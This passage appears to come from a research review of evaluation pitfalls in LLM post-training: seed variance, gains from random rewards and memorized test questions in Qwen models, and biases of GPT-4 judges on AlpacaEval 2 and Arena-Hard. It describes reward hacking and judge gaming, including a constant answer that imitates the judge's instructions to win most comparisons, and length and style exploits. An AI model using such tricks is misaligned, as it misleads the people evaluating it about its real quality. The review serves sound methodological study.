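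Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for theirs, and the same method gives about 0.3 to 3.1 points for a measured standard deviation of 0.5. The intervals barely overlap, so the disagreement between the two estimates is probably real.

Much of the spread between runs may come from how the Greek test computes its score, which is an average over mathematics, common sense and logic. The lowest-scoring run did badly mainly in logic, where it scored 35.6%, against 56.2% and 54.0% for the others. If the three subjects have equal weight, removing logic gives scores of about 86.2%, 85.3% and 87.6%, and the standard deviation drops from 4.4 points to about 1.2, close to what the 7B studies found.

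For each logic question, the model must label a statement true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing one seed cut the share of true statements that a model labeled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it had switched to answering "unknown". They describe this as a shift in the model's default answer, with no change in ability. The model in the poor run also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. Scale may therefore have had little to do with the drop, and their conclusion that single-run differences in accuracy are noise "at this scale" is too broad.

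The training also differed. LoRA adds new weights that start at random values, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained them for one pass through the data at a fairly high learning rate. Zheng and colleagues started from a shared SFT model and updated all of its weights in thousands of very small steps. They also sampled ten answers per problem, while the Greek test used one answer made of the most probable tokens, so a slight change in the model could flip a whole class of answers at once. The Greek model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the network for each token. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether this routing amplifies differences between seeds. No one has yet varied these factors one at a time.

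Scores on parts of a test can also vary more than the overall score. Across Zheng and colleagues' 32B runs, the share of wrong answers on hard programming problems had a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points, several times that of the overall score. For the less stable starting point in *PRIOR*, the pooled score varied by 1.1 points, but the score on one of the five benchmarks varied by 3.4.

For a university group, the size of this variation decides whether a careful comparison is affordable. Verma gives the usual formula for the number of training runs per method needed to detect a gain of $\Delta$ with 80% power, when runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$:

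$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The values $z_\alpha=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$ correspond to the usual 5% threshold and 80% power. With Verma's own estimate of 5 points for $\sigma$, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 runs per method. With the 4.4 points of the Greek study it takes 76, and with 1.2 points, the figure without the logic questions, about six. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when the number is this small. A group can still learn which of these cases applies to it by repeating its baseline a few times before it tests anything else.

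## Training with random or wrong rewards as a control

A fair baseline shows how much a model improved, but not which part of the training was responsible. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems changes several things at once. The model practices on many prompts, learns where to put its final answer, and comes to use some habits more than others. It also receives information about which answers are correct, and papers usually credit the gain to this information. Researchers can check by repeating the training with a reward that has nothing to do with correctness, much as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo. If the model improves just as much, the gain didn't depend on information about which answers were right.

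Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this control at the University of Washington, with co-authors at Ai2 and Berkeley. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR problems, with 16 answers per prompt. Only the reward changed:

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the known solution | 29.1 points | 14.2 points |
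| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column uses Hochlehnert and colleagues' higher baseline, on which the format reward gained nothing.

The gap between correct and random rewards is 7.7 points on either baseline, since both runs began with the same model. This gap is only a rough guide to the effect of correct rewards, not the direct estimate it would be in a drug trial, because a model that has already reached 71% has less room to improve and the two effects may not simply add together. The gap was 5.1 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage,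 and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Only the random reward carries no information about the right answers. Choosing wrong labels requires the answer key, and Shao and colleagues suspect that many of their wrong labels were close to the right answer. Some may have been right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a similar set of "wrong" labels, 16.4% of which were correct.

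Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B improved with every reward except the random one, which worked less reliably. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, while both OLMo models improved clearly with correct ones. A satisfactory explanation therefore has to account for why Qwen2.5-Math improved and why the gain didn't appear elsewhere.

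### A habit that happens to help

Shao and colleagues found that before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, to about 59.5%, which is roughly half of the 21.4-point gain.

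The researchers also prompted models to write code directly. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6, since neither benefits from writing code. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the others.

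Training with wrong rewards is generally risky. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on arithmetic puzzles in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing "python". The model trained with that checker solved 0.6% of the puzzles, compared with 85.6% when trained with a sound checker.

Code can't fully explain the gains, even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They suggest that training might also strengthen the model's habit of giving less repetitive answers.

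### How clipping could favor likely tokens

Training on a random reward should have no effect on average. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so an answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, and the expected update is zero. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, because most of the penalized ones are then correct too.

The clipping rule that GRPO takes over from PPO can upset this balance. For one token $y_t$ of an answer with advantage $\hat A$, the model maximizes

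$$\min\left(w_t\,\hat A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right), \qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that generated the current batch of answers, and clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Shao and colleagues used $\varepsilon=0.2$ and split each batch of 1,024 answers into eight updates. At the first update, $w_t$ is 1. By the later updates, the model has changed, and $w_t$ for some tokens is outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

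If $\hat A$ is positive, the update stops raising a token's probability once $w_t$ exceeds 1.2. If $\hat A$ is negative, it stops lowering the probability once $w_t$ falls below 0.8. With random rewards, the expected push on a token is therefore

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla_\theta w_t & \text{if } w_t<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le w_t\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta w_t & \text{if } w_t>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

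where $\mu$ is a positive constant. Inside the range, upward and downward pushes cancel. Outside it, only the pushes that bring the token back remain.

This rule treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 before the rule pushed it down, which is impossible, so it only gets pushed up. The rule pushes down a token with a probability of 0.02 as soon as it passes 0.024. Over many updates, the model writes more of what it already tended to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes Python.

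Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping causes the gain from random rewards by removing its effect in three ways, and the reliable gain disappeared. Two of the three changed the batch sizes so that each batch got a single update. This also meant an eighth as many updates, so those runs may have trained too little. When they deleted clipping from the code, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy. Clipping may therefore make the gain more reliable without being necessary for it.

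Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms by training the same model with random rewards. RLOO and a method called REBEL, which follow the true expected gradient more closely, left performance flat. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and harmed it with another. The researchers also built a toy problem with two equally good choices, in which GRPO drifted toward the choice that was more likely at the start, while the simpler REINFORCE algorithm did not.

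Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive an upper bound on clipping's contribution under random rewards and conclude that it is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's output more predictable, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. Shao and colleagues nevertheless made clipping their main explanation for the random-reward gains when they revised their paper in February 2026, and they now say those gains don't reflect "genuine capability improvements".

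Even if clipping matters, it acts on every model. It would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B and not Llama because of differences in what each model was already likely to write.

### Memorized test questions

A model may be likely to write an answer it has seen before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), mostly at Fudan University, tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of a problem and asking them to continue. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly.

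| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It is hard to see how a model could do that so often without having been trained on the problems. The contrast between the two AIME years also makes it more likely that contamination contributed to the gains Hochlehnert and colleagues found on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Wu and colleagues report similar memorization in the newer Qwen3.

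Finding that a test is contaminated doesn't prove that contamination caused the gain from random rewards, so Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. They trained on 700 of each length and held back 300. Because the correct values often have many decimals, they used a reward that rises as an answer gets closer. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

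They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory. But their new test also differs from MATH-500 in having long decimal answers, a graded reward and no word problems, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might be useless there for reasons unrelated to memory. Their explanation also relies on clipping, which they argue favors the high-probability tokens in memorized answers, while tokens in the 10-step calculations typically start with a probability near 0.5 and stay in the range where clipping is neutral.

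Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base models score much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could reach without the template. This is consistent with Chandak and colleagues' complaint about low baselines.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorized answers inside the network by altering the activity of individual layers and neurons. It traces a path in which middle layers retrieve a stored answer and later layers adapt to it. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to solve a question would also meet this criterion, so the study assumes its conclusion when it selects the sample.

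### Fit between model and task

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that bad rewards also helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of logic puzzle (Operation and Counterfactual), but not on the other tasks tested. Llama almost never writes code on these puzzles, so the Python explanation doesn't apply. The paper proposes that surprising results like these depend on model-task alignment, measured by pass@k on the task before training. A model that can already find the answer within a few attempts may need only a little training to give it more often.

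This predicts where random rewards might work, but it does not show why. A model will have a high pass@k on problems it has memorized, problems it can solve by an unreliable method, and problems where it usually knows the answer but puts it in the wrong format.

Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation based on the model's strength. Random rewards do damage when they go to a wrong answer, or when a right answer gets no reward while others in its group do. In their analysis, a model that is usually right suffers less total damage, so it is more likely to improve. They report gains under random rewards for Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen-Math, at sizes from 7B to 32B, and argue that contamination can't account for all of them. Their theory explains why bad rewards harm strong models less, but it is less clear why less damage should produce a large gain.

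Other evidence suggests that models learn nothing from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi measure the quality of a reward as $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward and $\rho^-$ is the chance that a right answer doesn't. A coin-flip reward has $J=0$. In one experiment they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the reward reversed on 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with no rewards reversed. It learned nothing when the reward was reversed on half the questions, which also makes $J=0$. That experiment used PPO and the general-purpose Qwen model, so it doesn't directly contradict Shao and colleagues.

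### Random rewards at different stages of pretraining

Mao, Yu and colleagues published the most informative test so far, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, in September 2026. They took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in pretraining and trained each on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards.

Early versions of OLMo 2 hardly improved with either correct or random rewards. A version from the end of the main pretraining stage started at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones. The next stage, mid-training, was shorter and used more high-quality and task-focused text. After five billion tokens of it, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from a starting point of 13.5%, because four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

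Memorized test items can't easily explain a gain on newly generated problems. But familiarity with this kind of problem may well matter, because the gain appeared soon after the model began reading task-focused text. The average effect of random rewards was also erratic across the twelve mid-training versions, ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain and exceeding 10 points in only three.

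Mao and colleagues then tested whether the quality of a model's own answers is the deciding factor. In 16 paired runs, they trained two versions of the model, one from the end of the main stage and one from early mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards.

| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, main-stage model | Average gain, mid-training model |
|---|---|---|
| Main-stage model | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
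| Mid-training model | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The mid-training model gained more from both sets. Both models were rewarded for the same mistakes, so the number of accidental rewards can't explain the difference between them, and Chen and colleagues' explanation is at best incomplete. The first row is weak evidence because one run of the mid-training model rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a gain of 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The second row doesn't depend on a single run.

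In another experiment, they replaced every question with random tokens. A mid-training version that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, no evaluation score was above 23%. The model can't have learned to solve problems from random tokens, so training must have made it better at using what it already knew.

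Mao and colleagues call this potential "reachability" and define it as the best average performance that a given kind of training can bring out within a fixed budget. The term describes the finding well but does little to explain it, because they measure reachability by the same improvement it is meant to explain.

The prompts also mattered when Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026). They used either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied conversations. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, the model improved with the mathematics prompts, but with the conversations it hardly changed on MATH and got worse on AMC. The two sets differ in size as well as subject, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a narrow topic from that of heavy repetition.

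As of late 2026, no single mechanism explains all of these results. The most plausible account combines several: training with uninformative rewards strengthens something the model already does, such as recalling an answer, writing Python or following a format, and the score rises if that behavior helps on the test. Clipping can contribute to this strengthening, and chance determines the outcome of many individual runs.

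### Results that rest on Qwen

For papers that used only Qwen models and older mathematics tests, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. Suppose a university group proposes a reward based on the model's confidence and reports a 20-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues got a 21.4-point gain from random rewards. Even if the group's result is reproducible, we may learn nothing from it about whether confidence is a useful reward.

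Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on ten models. One, TTRL, rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models and often failed on Llama and OLMo. These failures may be due to poor tuning, so they aren't conclusive evidence against the methods. Shao and colleagues didn't search extensively for suitable settings on the new models, and they used the same training example for all of them. Their version of single-example training reached 54.8% on Qwen2.5-7B, while the original team's released model scored 71.2%.

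Among Qwen results, claims that an easily obtained or noisy reward teaches reasoning are the most open to doubt. A comparison between two algorithms that both use correct rewards is safer because it doesn't depend on where the overall gain came from, although memorized questions can make the difference between them harder to see.

### Controls that would rescue such a claim

The most direct control is a random-reward run with the same prompts, settings and number of steps, and the new reward has to beat it. The control needs several seeds because results can vary widely between runs. In Mao and colleagues' best case, half of the eight runs improved sharply and the others ended near or below their starting point on average, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 points and a standard error of about 10 for the average. Researchers should compare averages, because picking the best run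 by its test score reintroduces information from the correct answers. One of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors, so five random-reward runs would need 960 processor-hours. That is expensive for a small group, but a smaller model would cost less.

A format-only reward and a better prompt are easier to interpret than random or wrong rewards, and sometimes cheaper to run. If adding one sentence about Python to the prompt raises the untrained model's score by 15 points, a new reward has to improve on that higher score. Researchers can also report separately whether an answer is right and whether it has the required format. Scoring programs differ in how strictly they enforce the format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how much of the gain on other subjects comes from answer format, describes a scoring program for Qwen2.5-Math that searches the text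 for a letter when a multiple-choice answer isn't in the expected place.

New questions protect against memorized answers. LiveMathBench and AIME 2025 worked for Qwen2.5, but each new model needs a test written after its training data was collected. Researchers can also generate problems, which gives them hundreds of questions instead of the 30 in AIME 2025. They still need the random-reward run, because Mao and colleagues' models improved on generated problems even when training gave them no information about correctness.

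Finally, the method should work on a second model family, with its settings tuned as carefully as they were for Qwen. An open model such as OLMo is especially useful because researchers can search its training data for the test questions. If the new reward beats random rewards on both families and on new questions, the improvement is unlikely to come from Qwen having memorized test questions or from its tendency to use Python.

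## Audits of borrowed judges and preference data

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not an explanation of the moon landing. Researchers studying preference optimization therefore tend to use one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models to label the training pairs and another to judge which trained model gives better answers. If the two GPT-4 models make the same errors, a method can score higher by training a model to repeat them.

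### How AlpacaEval 2 produces a score

The instructions in AlpacaEval 2 resemble requests that people typed into a public demo of Stanford's Alpaca model. Scoring a model takes four steps:

1. The model answers all 805 instructions.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, in the version gpt-4-1106-preview, compares each answer with one that the same version wrote earlier. The order of the two answers is random, and the output is a probability that the new answer is better.
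3. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.
4. A regression estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had the same length.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added the fourth step because the raw win rate was easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% when told to be concise.

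Their regression predicts the judge's verdict on instruction $x$ from three terms:

$$\Pr\left[\text{model wins on } x\right] = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The number $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The function tanh levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for how hard the instruction is for the baseline ($\gamma_x$) and how much that difficulty affects this model's results ($\psi$). After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions.

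Suppose $\theta=-0.5$, $\phi=0.8$, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the predicted raw win rate is 53%. Removing the length term as well lowers it to 38%.

With the correction, the detailed and concise versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 51.6% and 41.9%. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while an open Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were almost twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

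That last figure is less reassuring for a paper comparing loss functions, because it covers 38 models of very different quality. A judge can rank those correctly without being able to tell apart two versions of the same 8B model. The correction also treats length purely as a bias, so if a method's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the regression may remove some of the real improvement.

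### How Arena-Hard produces a score

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard at Berkeley from 200,000 prompts that people sent to Chatbot Arena. They grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, each prompt had. They dropped prompts with fewer than six qualities and took two from each of 250 good topics.

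The baseline is an older GPT-4, gpt-4-0314, and the judge is again gpt-4-1106-preview. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It judges every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley-Terry model converts the verdicts into a win rate, and repeatedly resampling them gives a confidence interval. Scoring one model cost about $20.

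Li and colleagues report 98.6% agreement with human rankings, but this compares a version of their benchmark that controls for style with human votes corrected in the same way. Agreement between the plain version and ordinary votes was 90.9%, counting only pairs of models that both rankings can separate with confidence. Agreement on this measure also varied with the judge, at 84.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 66.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 65.6% for Llama-3-70B.

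### When the judge is switched off

Nobody can now produce an official score on either benchmark in the usual way. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0314 shut down on 26 March 2026, six months after OpenAI announced the shutdown. An April 2026 notice listed gpt-4-1106-preview again, with a shutdown date of 23 October, but a user pointed out in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* that the model had already gone. Both dates have now passed. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but a small research group can hardly count on that.

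Losing gpt-4-0314 does little harm because Arena-Hard includes that model's stored answers. Losing the judge would be more harmful, since it has to evaluate every new model's answers.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), led from the University of Sydney, appeared a month before the shutdown. It addresses a weakness in DPO. If the reference model strongly favors the rejected answer, DPO's training signal fades once the trained model favors that answer less strongly than the reference does, even if the trained model still prefers it. The paper's method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs. HyPO is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same name.

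Their main results compare nine methods in four settings, and gpt-4-1106-preview scored all 36 trained models on both benchmarks. On Llama-3-8B, Hybrid-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.7%, compared with 30.7% for SimPO and 24.3% for DPO.

After the shutdown, those numbers are still a valid record of what one judge preferred, and anyone who has the stored verdicts can refit the length regression. But researchers can no longer use that judge to score a new method and compare the result with 34.7%, or test whether it would give the same verdicts again.

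The remedy is to score everything again with another judge, which means about 65,000 verdicts for 36 models. This would cost about $1,080 at the prices Li and colleagues give, $10 per model for AlpacaEval 2 and $20 for Arena-Hard. That is affordable if the team kept the models or their answers. Otherwise, somebody has to train the models again.

Yuan and colleagues point out that their evaluation can be adapted to other judges, but changing the judge may change the ranking. When Qu and colleagues re-scored Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-8B models with GPT-4.1, every preference-trained model fell below the SFT model. A different judge could similarly erase Hybrid-DPO's lead, or it could widen it.

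OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that the replacement judge, GPT-4.1, would also shut down, on 14 January 2027. Three months is half the minimum notice stated on the same page for generally available models, and it is less time than many conferences take to review a paper. New studies still use the old benchmark's name. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), a November paper on using fewer preference labels, reports AlpacaEval 2 results for models of one to eight billion parameters. Readers need to know which judge produced any such score from late 2026, and when.

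### Length as a substitute for quality

The length problem begins in the reward models, before evaluation. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical questions (Stack) and synthetic dialogue preferences (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

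They then sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the rise within groups was only 2% of the total, and the rest came from writing longer answers. The share within groups was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit.

Next they dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. As a further control, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives win rates against ordinary SFT answers, judged by simulated annotators that run on OpenAI models.

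| Preferences | PPO with reward model | PPO with length reward | Longest of eight SFT answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did as well as a learned one. On WebGPT, picking the longest answer gave an average of 141 tokens and no improvement, while the model trained on length had a 56% win rate with an average of only 118 tokens. Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length that the judges favored. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the SFT model kept the longer answers from becoming repetitive and made them more descriptive.

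The study's reward models had learned little besides length. The WebGPT reward model ranked 61.5% of pairs correctly, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The study covered one 7B model and the reward models of 2023, so we can't infer from it how much of a current method's gain comes from length.

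Comparing raw and length-controlled win rates gives a rough indication of how much of a method's lead comes from longer answers. When Yuan and colleagues started from Mistral's instruction-tuned 7B model, Hybrid-DPO beat SimPO by 7.9 points on the raw win rate (47.9% to 40.0%) but by only 0.5 points after length control. Most of its apparent advantage there probably came from longer answers. On the Llama-3-8B base model, length control reduced the lead only from 7.4 points to 4.0.

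### Style, constant answers and unstable verdicts

Formatting has similar effects. Li and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-70B on Arena-Hard with different instructions about style. It got 44.5% without any instruction, 53.5% when asked for more detail and 37.5% when asked not to use markdown (the markup behind headings, lists and bold text). The scores spanned 16 points with no change to the model's weights.

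Their remedy extends length control to formatting. They add the answer's length and its density of headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model, then remove the estimated effect of each. The range shrank to 6.8 points, and asking for detail no longer raised the score. But the version told to use markdown dropped from 44.9% to 34.9%, well below the version with no instruction. Heavy formatting may have made those answers worse, or the correction may have been too strong.

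In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared judges' preferences with more objective tests of knowledge, safety and instruction-following. They found no correlation between the two, and the judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. This doesn't contradict the high agreement with human votes that Li and colleagues reported, because people who vote on a website may not check the facts either. A win rate may therefore predict popularity fairly well but be weak evidence of correctness.

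In the most extreme audit, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues submitted the same text as the answer to every prompt. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge treated part of the answer as the task. Even with length control, the text achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and it scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard.

This is not evidence that ordinary papers cheat in this way, since such a text is obvious to anyone who reads the answers. The danger is greater when a judge supplies the reward during training, because an optimizer may find a less obvious version of the same trick. Dubois and colleagues had already found a milder weakness. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact the ones that compared well with the baseline. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the length correction raised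 it to 25.9%. Adding a penalty to the regression reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

Judges are also inconsistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models compare six answers to each of 650 questions in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. A reliable judge should pick the same answer in either order, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while one model wrote all six in the hard version. The best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. The hard version is closer to the usual academic comparison, in which several methods start from the same SFT model and produce similar answers.

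In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The scores and comparisons conflicted in 23.3% of cases. The researchers counted a conflict even when two answers both scored 4 and the judge preferred one in a direct comparison, which may only mean that a five-point scale is too coarse. Using a finer scale and averaging all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, reduced conflicts to 14.9%. In a separate test, combining the probabilities from both orders of a pair cut violations of the A-B-C rule from 15.2% to 4.4%.

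Consistency isn't accuracy, however. A judge that always chose the longer answer would pass both of Feng and colleagues' tests perfectly.

### Judges related to the model's teacher

A judge may also favor text that resembles its own. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline each time:

| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4 (June 2023) | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
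|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, and Dubois and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but is often smaller than the differences between models. It is still large compared with the gains reported in papers on new losses. Mistral Large scored itself 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it. It also scored the other three models higher, by 6.9 points on average, so it favored itself by about 6 points more than it favored them. The same calculation gives 8.5 points for Claude 3 Opus. Part of this could be a genuine difference in taste.

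In academic post-training, a judge more often grades a model that learned from it or from a closely related model than it grades itself. Dawei Li and colleagues (2025) call the resulting bias *Preference Leakage*. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 both to write training answers for smaller Mistral and Qwen models and to judge the results. Each judge tended to favor the models trained on its own answers. The paper distinguishes cases where the judge and the model that wrote the training answers are the same, where one was trained from the other, and where both belong to one family.

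The standard recipe has this problem because GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. If a model learns a quirk that the two share, it counts as an improvement. The effect should be strongest when a preference-trained model is compared with its SFT starting point, since only the preference-trained model was trained on the labels. Comparisons between models trained on the same labels with different losses are fairer, although the model that fits the labels more closely may still gain from the quirks.

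*AERO* has a tighter version of this loop, in which the same reward model supplies the preference labels and the win rates used to measure how few labels the method needs. This is a reasonable test of whether training reaches its own target, but not of whether people would like the answers. For that, the paper relies on AlpacaEval 2.

### What is in UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* at Tsinghua University. They took prompts from public datasets and collected four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also wrote a critique with an overall score from 1 to 10. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models, so it sometimes rated its own answers.

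Four answers per prompt make six possible pairs, or about 384,000 pairs across the 64,000 prompts. The version commonly used in academic work keeps only one pair per prompt, with the top-scoring answer as the winner.

That choice made one error especially harmful. The data company Argilla noticed that some answers with scathing critiques had an overall score of 10, when the score should evidently have been 1. A false 10 puts a bad answer at the top of its group, so the pair is likely to teach the model the opposite of GPT-4's assessment. Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four separate ratings, and the Tsinghua group later corrected the scores. Several versions of the dataset now circulate, so a paper that names only "UltraFeedback" doesn't identify which one it used.

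Some of UltraFeedback's prompts also come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Researchers often use TruthfulQA to check whether preference training has harmed a model's factual accuracy. Cleaned versions of UltraFeedback leave those prompts out. Yuan and colleagues train on UltraFeedback and report TruthfulQA scores, so the version they used matters for those scores, though it matters less for their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

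Compared with the preference data of large developers, UltraFeedback is small:

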